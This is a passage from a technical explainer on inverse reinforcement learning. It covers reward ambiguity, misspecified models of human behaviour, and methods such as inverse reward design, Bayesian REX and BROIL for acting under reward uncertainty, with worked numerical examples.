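They compared the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. The new environment differed in its clinical dynamics, discount factor and level of randomness in the policy. The demonstrations covered 2,500 episodes of 20 steps, and the new environment supplied 25,000. In the setting with the least random target policy, the coupled method cut the mean squared error in estimated state values from 83.38 to 6.74. But regret fell only about 2%, from 0.171 to 0.168. In a setting with more randomness, it fell about 4%, from 0.0595 to 0.0570.

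The more accurate value estimates are useful to someone who needs to know how well a treatment policy will work, but they made little difference to the policy itself, because both methods mostly ranked the treatments the same way. A third method, which corrected the sequential solution, had almost four times the coupled method's error in the reward but practically the same regret. As with Euclidean distance earlier, the size of the error in R-hat did not reliably predict its consequences.

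Coupling leaves the reward ambiguous, so Hao and colleagues first fix the average reward of a reference policy in every state. In the sepsis test, the reference policy was to give no treatment. With unlimited data, the sequential and coupled methods give the same answer, so both are wrong if the reference rewards are wrong. Setting them all to zero, for example, would make an untreated hour equally good for a healthy patient and a dying one. The recovered reward would still fit the old behaviour, since shaping can make up the difference, but the policy for the new dynamics could be badly wrong.

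The method needs no experiments on people, because the demonstrator acts in only one environment. But it assumes that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model, or a close variant with a known default policy. Records from the new environment can't correct a misreading of the demonstrator, because they contain no information about what the demonstrator wanted.

### Choosing one reward from those that fit

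If an engineer has no second environment and no reason to believe that the reward depends only on the state, many rewards fit the demonstrations, but the machine still has to act. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) sort existing methods for handling this ambiguity into three groups. Best-case methods take any reward that fits and hope it's the right one. Worst-case methods choose the policy that minimises the largest regret across all rewards that fit. Average-case methods minimise the average regret across those rewards.

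Suppose a driver always takes the motorway, and all we know is that the coast road is worse by between 0 and 2. Roadworks now make the motorway worse by 1.2. Ng and Russell's algorithm picks the widest margin, so it sets the original gap at 2 and stays on the motorway. If every gap is equally likely, the average gap is 1, so an average-case method switches to the coast road. A worst-case method also switches, because staying could be worse by up to 1.2 and switching by at most 0.8.

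Worst-case methods can be too cautious and are generally hard to compute in large problems. Average-case methods are easier because they only plan for the average reward, or centroid, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Lazzati and Metelli derive formulas for the centroid under all three standard behavioural models and give an algorithm that estimates it from recorded demonstrations alone. The resulting policy can also satisfy a new constraint, such as a limit on fuel.

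The average depends on how much weight we give each reward. Lazzati and Metelli show that a natural choice, treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours some policies over others. For example, a driver might reach a junction with one route home on the left and two on the right, where only the routes carry rewards. If the three rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the best route is on the right two thirds of the time, so the prior favours turning right before we observe the driver. Lazzati and Metelli instead use priors that make every policy a demonstrator might show equally likely.

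The original prior may not have been wrong, since a driver with two options on the right is probably more likely to find the best one there. The new prior also depends on the demonstration environment, so moving the same driver to a different town would change our initial beliefs about what the driver wants, which is odd if R* describes only the driver's preferences.

Choosing the centroid of the rewards that fit the demonstrations is sensible when nothing else is available. It requires nothing more from the demonstrator, but it also adds no information. If those rewards differ greatly in the new environment, their average may not match anyone's preferences. The true reward may not even be among them if the demonstrator is imperfect.

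### Learners that don't share the demonstrator's dynamics

So far, the learner has inferred the reward using the dynamics the demonstrator faced. A robot that learns from videos of people may not know those dynamics and may use its own instead. Luca Viano and colleagues studied this mismatch in 2021 for maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose a person crosses a stream on a narrow plank and never falls, while a robot falls one time in ten. If the algorithm assumes that the person had the robot's balance, no policy can match the demonstrations, in which the person always uses the plank and never falls. The maximum-entropy gradient then raises the reward for being on the plank and lowers the reward for falling, even though the person only wanted to get across. With the resulting reward function, R-hat, the robot might still choose the plank if there were a wide bridge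 beside it.

If the person's dynamics are known, the algorithm should use them to infer the reward and use the robot's dynamics only to plan. If they aren't known, the learner can try to be robust to a range of possibilities. RIME, an imitation method from 2022, does this without recovering a reward, by training one policy on demonstrations from randomly sampled dynamics. In tests by Villin and colleagues, its worst regret on unseen environments was 4.91 for the evenly varied list, close to the two-phase algorithm's 2.93. On the mixed list it was 24.47, against 13.63. A single cautious policy worked fairly well when the environments differed moderately, but not when some required quite different behaviour.

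Perfect knowledge of the physical dynamics may not be enough to recover a human demonstrator's reward, because people act on what they believe. For example, someone might walk to a closed café because they think it is open.

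## Errors in the assumed model of human behaviour

False beliefs are only one of the ways in which people depart from the standard behavioural models, and these departures are the basis of a sceptical argument about inverse reinforcement learning:

1. An algorithm can't infer a reward from behaviour without a behavioural model.
2. Every available model of human behaviour is wrong in places.
3. A small error in the model can cause a large error in the recovered reward.
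4. So nobody should trust a reward recovered from human behaviour.

Almost all researchers accept that the assumed models of human behaviour are wrong, but they disagree about whether an algorithm could learn the model along with the reward, and about how much harm a small error in the model does.

### Learning the reward and the biases together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined the idea of learning a person's reward function R and planner p from the same behaviour. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blind spots. The person's policy is π = p(R), and the algorithm has to infer the pair (p, R) from π.

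Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by giving the algorithm perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy. It still can't find the right pair, because every reward function fits. Whatever R we choose, there is a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π, so p(R) = π. Three of the pairs that fit are extreme:

- **Fully rational.** The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The person wants to do exactly what they do.
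- **Anti-rational.** The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. The person hates everything they do and does it anyway.
- **Indifferent.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless.

A chess beginner who leaves her queen undefended may want to win but look only one move ahead. Her moves are also consistent with her wanting to lose the queen, with her always doing the opposite of what she wants, and with her wanting nothing at all. Each of these three explanations pairs a reward function with a model of how she chooses moves, and each predicts every move perfectly, as does the correct pair.

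Demonstrations in a second environment can help separate rewards that fit equally well in the first, but only if the planner is known. Otherwise, each of the three extreme planner-reward pairs can explain the new actions too.

A machine that makes no assumptions about the planner therefore risks high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, which shows that for any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. To see why, compare a reward function R with its negative. Under R, the regret of a policy π is max J − J(π). Under −R, it is J(π) − min J. The two add up to max J − min J, so at least one of them must be half of this range or more. If we choose the R with the widest range, that is half the largest regret possible. Both R and −R fit the behaviour, so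 the machine can't use the data to rule out whichever one gives the higher regret.

### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

A learner with no preference among hypotheses can't learn anything, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this remedy fails here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, and argue as follows:

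1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short extra instruction, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. We can build each extreme pair from the policy with a short instruction, such as "reward whatever the policy does". These pairs are therefore hardly more complex than the policy.
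3. It follows that all three are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

At best, then, the correct pair is as simple as the extreme ones. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is considerably more complex, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a correct planner would need its exact size in both cases. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and even within one person, so any particular answer contains many details that the policy doesn't determine. The claim that the correct pair is more complex is only a conjecture. Proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable pair, which would probably solve the original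 problem.

Another part of the result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, we can negate the reward and have the planner treat every reward as its negative. The two changes cancel, so the new pair also fits, and it is about as simple as the old one. For example, the chess beginner who wants to win but looks only one move ahead makes the same moves as a player who wants to lose but chooses moves like a short-sighted person trying to win. If a machine attributed the second player's reward to the beginner, it would help her to lose.

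These claims hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the correct pair could have the shortest program of all, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit the claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation are short. Even a small constant can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. A pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. The prior might therefore strongly favour either the chess player or her twin, depending on the language rather than on what the player wants.

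### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation. They call these assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which goals are likely. They suggest that an algorithm could use such assumptions too, and hope that a few minimal ones would be enough to infer the rest from data.

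One option is to study a person's planner in a task with a known reward and assume that it stays the same in other tasks. Suppose an experimenter pays someone 2 units more for choosing A than for choosing B, and they choose A 80% of the time. If they are Boltzmann-rational and care only about the payment, then 2β = ln 4, so β is about 0.69. If they then choose C over D 90% of the time, the reward gap between C and D is ln 9 / 0.69, or about 3.2 units. Without the paid task, the choices between C and D would determine only the product of β and the gap. The estimate is wrong if the person chooses carelessly for small payments but carefully between C and D.

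Another option is to assume that the planner is close to rational. This excludes the anti-rational and indifferent pairs, but not the fully rational one, under which every mistake reflects a preference. Ruling out that pair requires a further assumption about how flexible the reward can be or which mistakes are likely.

A third proposal is to treat biases as the best use of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved, and to infer from this which planners to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely hard to carry out. They also point out that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly what evolution selects for.

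Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from data in 2019. Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite an early version of the work, call it a promising first attempt. They describe a planner with many adjustable parameters that starts out noisily rational and adapts to fit a systematically irrational agent. Shah and colleagues also used demonstrations from several similar tasks, since the same bias should show up in all of them, but they concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Skalse and Abate note that Shah and colleagues reported significant practical problems even when they learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps.

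So an algorithm needs at least some assumptions about human behaviour, but it doesn't need a complete behavioural model in advance. It can learn part of the model from tasks with known rewards.

### Models of biased people

Manu Orsini and colleagues found in 2021 that human demonstrations differ detectably from data generated by the standard models. People also tend to repeat their errors, which noisy models handle badly. If one action's reward is 2 lower than another's, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks the worse action about 12% of the time, so a single slip is unremarkable. But the probability of picking it ten times in a row is about 6 in 10 billion under this model, so the algorithm will infer that someone who does so prefers it. A noisy model inferred in the same way that Alice, who kept putting off her paper, didn't care about it.

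Researchers have responded by building specific biases into the model. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences and biases, such as hyperbolic discounting or short-sighted planning. Others have modelled attitudes to risk and the habit of planning in large steps before filling in the details. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues estimated what demonstrators believed about the environment's dynamics. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that this made the recovered rewards more accurate.

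In 2021, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan compared many biases by treating them as changes to Bellman's recursion. They found that assuming the wrong model of the demonstrator could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduced them. They also found that a biased demonstrator can reveal more than an optimal one, provided the algorithm knows the bias. For example, suppose someone must choose between good health later, which is worth 10 to them, and a slice of cake now, which is worth between 0 and 10. An optimal person always refuses the cake, so we learn nothing about how much they like it. A person who gives later rewards half their proper weight refuses only if the cake is worth less than 5, so we learn from their choice whether its value is above or below 5.

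These models help with the biases they include, but people have many biases at once. An algorithm that allows for hyperbolic discounting will still infer the wrong reward from the walk to the closed café if it assumes that the person's beliefs are accurate.

A behavioural model must also specify which options the person was choosing from. In 2020, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan showed that errors of this kind, called choice-set misspecification, can be catastrophic. Suppose a shopper likes strawberry yoghurt best, but the shop has sold out, so she buys plain 80% of the time and lemon 20%. A household robot wrongly believes that strawberry was on the shelf. If her reward for strawberry were 1 higher than for plain, the robot would expect her to buy strawberry on about 68% of visits, and the probability that she wouldn't buy it in ten visits would be about 1 in 100,000. The robot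 concludes that she doesn't like strawberry, and becomes more certain with every visit. She made no mistake, and the robot's model of how she chooses between yoghurts may be perfect except that it includes an option she didn't have.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

How much harm an imperfect model does depends on the kind of imperfection. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors leave the recovered reward usable. In their setting, the algorithm assumes a behavioural model f, but the person really follows a different model g. With unlimited data, the algorithm sees the policy g(R*) and returns an R-hat that would explain this policy if f were correct:

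f(R-hat) = g(R*)

They then ask for which g the result is always good enough. A lenient standard requires R-hat to have the same optimal policies as R*, and a strict one requires R-hat to rank all policies in the same order as R* does.

The optimality model fails the lenient standard for every possible error. It assumes that the actions a person takes are exactly the best ones. If the person ever takes an action that isn't among the best, or never takes a particular action that is, R-hat has the wrong optimal policies.

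The Boltzmann model is much more robust, meeting the lenient standard for any person who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. Suppose three routes are worth 3, 2 and 0, and a driver takes the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. This driver isn't Boltzmann-rational, because they take the two worse routes equally often even though one is worth more. With β = 1, the algorithm infers that the best route is worth ln 8 (about 2.08) more than each of the others, which it rates as equal. This correctly identifies the best route, but if that route closes, a machine using R-hat will rank the route worth 2 no higher than the one worth 0.

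The guarantee also fails if the person's most common action isn't the best one. In a chess position where the beginner usually falls into a trap, the algorithm will infer that falling into it is her best move.

Under the strict standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, which just rescales the reward, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong α, the weight on randomness. The two noisy models can't be substituted for each other, as the earlier example of a driver with three equally good routes showed.

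### Slightly wrong discount factors and dynamics

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even under the lenient standard. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved this for almost any sensible behavioural model, but they expected R-hat to be nearly right if the assumed values were nearly right.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a small error in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. It measured this error with the STARC distance, replacing the yes-or-no standards of their previous paper. If actions affect where the agent goes, even a slightly wrong discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward function is within 0.5 of the true one. The same holds for a slight error in the assumed dynamics. A distance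 of 0.5 is very large, since most pairs of reward functions are about that far apart.

The cause is the same as in transfer, where reward shaping that cancels out under one discount factor leaves a remainder under another. Here, though, the mismatch is between the person and the algorithm's assumptions about them, so it can make the recovered reward wrong even in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations.

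Such mismatches are hard to avoid with human demonstrators. Skalse and Abate note that studies give a fairly wide range of estimates for how quickly people discount the future. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that people underestimate inertia when predicting a projectile's motion and overestimate their control over random events.

As with transfer, these theorems describe the worst case, and restricting the reward function can weaken the effect. In an extreme example from Skalse and Abate, only one transition in the environment has any reward, so a wrong discount factor does no harm because it doesn't affect which policies are optimal. A restriction like this helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

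### Small errors in the observed policy

Even an algorithm with the right discount factor and dynamics must estimate a person's policy from a limited number of actions, and its behavioural model may be slightly wrong in other ways. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that small errors in the policy are harmless only if very different reward functions always lead to noticeably different policies. They show that no continuous behavioural model has this property. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour, and both noisy models are continuous.

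Suppose option A's reward is 0.02 higher than option B's. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses A 50.5% of the time. If A's reward is instead 0.02 lower, they choose it 49.5% of the time. The two policies differ by only one percentage point, but the reward functions are at a STARC distance of 1 because they rank the two options in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate concede that this example isn't very worrying by itself, because a person is unlikely to be so close to indifferent about everything, and an error would do such a person little harm. But they show that excluding reward functions below some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can be large and still consist almost entirely of shaping, with only a tiny part that affects decisions.

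Putting limits on the part that does affect decisions would help more. If the gap between A and B is at least 1 in either direction, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses the better option at least 73% of the time, so an error of one percentage point can't reverse the conclusion. We would also need an upper limit, because someone with very strong preferences almost never takes the worse options and so reveals little about how they rank them. With both limits, the theorem no longer applies, although the error we could tolerate might still be very small.

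### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic about the same question, although they also begin with a negative result. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, which the algorithm estimates by maximising the probability of the demonstrations under its assumed policy. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π*(a | s) / π̂(a | s)) over the person's actions, where π* is the person's real policy and π̂ is the assumed one. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and about 0.19 if the person chooses A 80% of the time and the model predicts 50%.

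The negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations and any small limit on the divergence, there is a demonstrator within that limit whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. Hong and colleagues construct this demonstrator by adding to the assumed policy a strong attraction to the exact actions in the dataset. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the only observed action is 1. The algorithm infers that the person likes high numbers, but the person actually likes low ones and is also strongly drawn to a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the assumed and real policies are almost identical overall.

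No real person has biases that happen to match a dataset in this way. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude such cases, and arrive at one called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards everywhere by at least some constant c. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition, and if the data single out one best θ,

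average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

where θ̂ is the estimate and θ* the truth. The divergence counts only the states that the person visits, and only under the person's true reward, so the model can be wrong about people with other goals.

The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the largest possible error in θ requires a model with a quarter of the divergence. The constant c can also be small. In a Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1 and a reward gap of up to 3, c is only about 0.045, so a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of about 0.67 in the gap.

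Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor or the dynamics. This bound is loose, so its conflict with Skalse and Abate is only apparent. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the bound is 400, which is far too high to be informative.

The condition can fail even in simple environments. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. Seeing someone go up is therefore evidence for two separate ranges of θ, and a slightly inaccurate model could favour the wrong range.

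### Simulated biases and ten human pilots

Hong and colleagues tested more natural biases in two kinds of environment. In three small gridworlds, an agent could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearby waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The algorithm was given everything except the goal's value, and assumed a noisily optimal demonstrator. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated the risk of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. A demonstrator that underestimates the risk heads for the goal even when the waypoint is the better choice, so the algorithm can overestimate the goal's value. In all three gridworlds, small divergences from the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

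The other environment was *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning to fly. Again, the error in the inferred position grew gradually with the divergence.

Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The human pilots tended to compensate poorly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. An algorithm that assumes they are skilled may therefore infer the wrong location for the pad. The researchers started with a model of a nearly optimal pilot and gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As its share increased, the estimated location became more accurate, and they saw no sign that a small error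 in the model could cause a very large error in the estimate.

This result is encouraging, but it is a limited test of reward inference from human behaviour. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on ten people's pooled flights, so differences between the pilots disappeared. The improved models also contained part of the right answer, because the researchers built them from the same human policy they were trying to model. They could do this because they knew where the pad was in every flight. For choices about a career or diet, nobody has demonstrations labelled with the true reward. The algorithm also had to find only one number, in a task whose purpose everyone already knew.

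### Why the two analyses disagree

Skalse and Abate (2024) object to three features of Hong and colleagues' analysis. The analysis measures reward error by squared distance between parameters, which misleads for the same reasons as Euclidean distance. It assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. It also relies on strong log-concavity without establishing whether this usually holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations. They chose to measure error in θ because the purpose of a reward is to work in unknown environments, and some environments will always turn a small disagreement between rewards into a large loss. Their bound therefore doesn't limit regret under new dynamics.

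The last two objections are closely connected. If we can change a reward without changing the behaviour, as we can by adding shaping, the log-probability of every action stays constant along that change. Strong log-concavity rules this out, because it requires the log-probability to curve in every direction. Hong and colleagues' conditions therefore exclude the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate use to show that a slightly wrong discount factor can be disastrous. In the gridworlds, only the value of the goal was unknown, so the algorithm had no shaped alternatives to choose from.

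Both results are correct, but they apply to different problems. If an engineer knows which few features matter and needs only their weights, a fairly accurate behavioural model will often give a fairly accurate reward. If a neural network can represent almost any reward function, a fairly accurate behavioural model may not give an accurate reward, and improving the model may not improve the reward. An engineer can avoid this problem by restricting the possible rewards, but the restricted set may exclude the true one. For example, a model of driving that includes only time and tolls has no shaped alternatives, but it also can't represent a driver's fear of bridges. If the driver takes a detour to avoid a bridge, the algorithm has to attribute the detour to time or tolls.

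The sceptical argument therefore does not hold for every use of inverse reinforcement learning. It is much more convincing for ambitious value learning, where nobody can list the relevant features or check the result against a known objective.

Skalse and Abate recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and examining the recovered rewards before relying on them. They also suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and training policies with methods that allow for a wrong reward.

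## Acting under uncertainty about the reward

Skalse and Abate advise training policies with methods that allow for a wrong reward. This leads to an approach in which a machine keeps many candidate rewards instead of choosing a single R-hat. It looks for behaviour that does tolerably well under all of them, or asks a person when the candidates imply different actions.

### A written reward as evidence

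*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to rewards that engineers write by hand. In its example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target, but she doesn't consider lava. Her function still assigns lava some value, so a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive through lava.

What Alice wrote is good evidence about what she wants on grass and dirt, and almost no evidence about lava. To make this precise, suppose rewards are weighted sums of features. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights Alice wrote, M̃ the environment she had in mind, and φ̃ the average feature totals of a robot that optimises w̃ in M̃. Alice is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour in M̃ is good by her own standards:

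P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to the choice of a reward function instead of an action. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ) over every reward Alice could have written, with φ the feature totals each would have produced. If M̃ has no lava, the lava total is zero for all of them. The lava weight then has no effect on the numerator or on Z(w), so if the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, the posterior for it is just the prior.

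Computing Z(w) exactly means solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. One approximation samples only a few of these rewards. Another runs the robot on w̃ in M̃, treats the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations, and applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to them. The second works because, on this view, a written reward only indicates which behaviour is good in the training environment.

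### Crossing the lava

Suppose each step has a reward of −1. A 5-step route to the target crosses 3 lava cells, and a 9-step route avoids lava. The weight on each lava cell is equally likely to be −2, 0 or +2.

| Lava weight | Short route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −11 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +2 | +1 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
| Worst case | −11 | −9 |

A robot that maximises expected return takes the short route, even if the possible weights are −200, 0 and +200, because the average return is still −5. Uncertainty about the reward therefore doesn't make a robot cautious by itself. The planning rule has to penalise uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning, which picks the safe route. A later extension, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the candidate reward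 functions. The safe route fits this aim because its value is the same under every candidate.

Under worst-case planning, a change that affects no decision under a single reward, such as shaping, can reverse the decision when there are several candidate rewards. For example, adding 20 to the value of both routes under the −2 candidate changes no decision under that candidate, but it makes the short route worth 9, −5 or +1 and the safe route 11, −9 or −9. The worst cases are now −5 and −9, so the robot takes the short route and drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dealt with this by measuring every candidate against a common reference point. In their tests, the best reference was the average behaviour in the training environment, though they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

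### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on simulated grids called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They counted how many runs entered a lava cell. In the easy version, the robot had a feature that indicated lava. In the harder version, it had only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The written reward was meant to be 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers either fitted it directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, or trained a classifier and based the reward on its output.

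Inverse reward design with worst-case planning avoided lava substantially better than taking the written reward literally. It did about as well with the raw numbers as in the easy version. Both methods did worse with the classifier, which could only label lava cells as dirt, grass or target and sometimes labeled them as target.

The method also helped when the robot had two sensors whose readings matched in training but differed in the test, where one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Rewards based on either sensor fit the training behaviour equally well, so the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

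This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to using the posterior well, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed that idea.

Worst-case planning also protects only against the candidates it includes. If the short route crossed one lava cell instead of three, its worst-case value would be −7, which is better than −9, so the cautious robot would take it. But if the true lava weight were −20, which is not among the candidates, the route would be worth −25. The experiments also didn't test how well people's mistakes fit the model, because the researchers wrote or sampled the rewards themselves.

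### Sampling rewards for Atari games

Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to plan afresh for every candidate reward, and for an Atari game it needed more than ten hours of training to produce a single sample. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, took planning out of the loop. Their method, Bayesian REX, works as follows:

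1. Collect demonstrations of varying quality, and record which of each pair is better.
2. Train a neural network to compress each game screen into 64 features, partly through tasks such as predicting the next screen, then freeze it.
3. Treat the reward as a weighted sum of these features, and sample the weights by how well they explain the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

Each demonstration's feature totals stay fixed, so checking a new set of weights takes only a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

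Given 12 poor demonstrations of each game, a policy trained on the average of the sampled rewards outscored the best demonstration in all five games tested. In *Breakout*, it averaged 390.7 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. Brown and colleagues also use the sampled rewards to flag suspicious policies. They compute a policy's return under each sampled reward and report the 5th percentile as a cautious lower bound.

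| Policy | True score | Average predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider*: best partly trained policy | 2,586.7 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| *Beam Rider*: does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| *Breakout*: trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| *Breakout*: never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| *Breakout*: most probable reward, after two more rankings | 401 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
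| *Breakout*: never releases the ball, after two more rankings | 0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

In *Beam Rider*, a player that does nothing survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. Small rewards for each step add up, so its average predicted return is the highest of any policy, but the lower bound correctly marks it as risky. In *Breakout*, the lower bound wrongly marks an excellent policy as risky, probably because no demonstration had reached the top layers of bricks, and marks a policy that never starts playing as low-risk. Adding one game from each of these two policies to the rankings corrected both errors, but the rankings came from the true game scores rather than from people, who can misjudge.

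### Mixing the average with the worst cases

Worst-case planning ignores how unlikely the worst case is. A self-driving car that planned this way might never merge onto a busy motorway. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise, BROIL, which chooses the policy that maximises

λ · (average return) + (1 − λ) · (average return over the worst cases)

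Both averages are over the posterior for the reward. The parameter α sets which cases count as the worst, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5%. The second average is called conditional value at risk, and unlike a simple percentile, it accounts for how bad the worst cases are. At λ = 1 the method plans for the average reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases.

With three lava cells and α = 2/3, the only worst case is the candidate −2. The short route scores −5λ − 11(1 − λ) and the safe route scores −9, so the robot takes the short route through the lava when λ is above 1/3. For a finite set of states with known dynamics, the problem is a linear programme. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions with unknown dynamics.

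Brown and colleagues first tried BROIL on a factory machine that ages through four stages. Leaving the machine alone costs little on average but occasionally costs a great deal, and these costs grow as it ages. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Policies with intermediate values of λ gave up a little average return for much better results in the worst cases.

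In a second test, a single demonstration crossed a grid on white cells and avoided red ones, but it didn't include a corner from which the quickest way out crosses red. The most cautious policy still took a shortcut through a red cell, because some candidate rewards penalize white cells too, which makes a long detour risky. When the researchers instead measured each policy's performance relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red cells because the demonstrator had never entered one. An engineer who wants a "cautious" policy therefore has to choose what to compare it with, as well as λ and α. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

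### One policy against many rewards

Another way to compare rewards on an equal footing is by regret, which doesn't change when we add a constant to both routes. In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zhou and Li use it in a method called PAGAR. PAGAR keeps every reward whose fitting error is below a threshold δ and, like the worst-case methods described earlier, looks for the policy π whose largest regret is smallest:

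min over π of max over r of [ max_π′ J_r(π′) − J_r(π) ]

where J_r is the expected return under candidate r. Training alternates between two steps. One searches the set for the reward under which the current policy, the "protagonist", falls furthest behind the best policy for that reward, the "antagonist". The other improves the protagonist on the reward it found.

Zhou and Li designed the method for cases with few demonstrations, or only one, and for cases where the dynamics change after the demonstrations. An earlier version, *PAGAR* (2023), reports better results than existing methods on complex tasks with limited demonstrations. The theory gives sufficient conditions for success, based on how well the suitable rewards in the set agree with the task, but an engineer can't check these conditions from the demonstrations alone.

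A robot that minimises its largest regret can still risk harm. In the lava example, the short route's largest regret is 2, which occurs if lava is bad. The safe route's largest regret is 10, which occurs if lava is good and the robot misses out on it. Given only these two routes, the robot crosses the lava. That is reasonable if a missed reward matters as much as an equally large loss, but not if the loss is irreversible and the weights understate it.

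### Asking during the task

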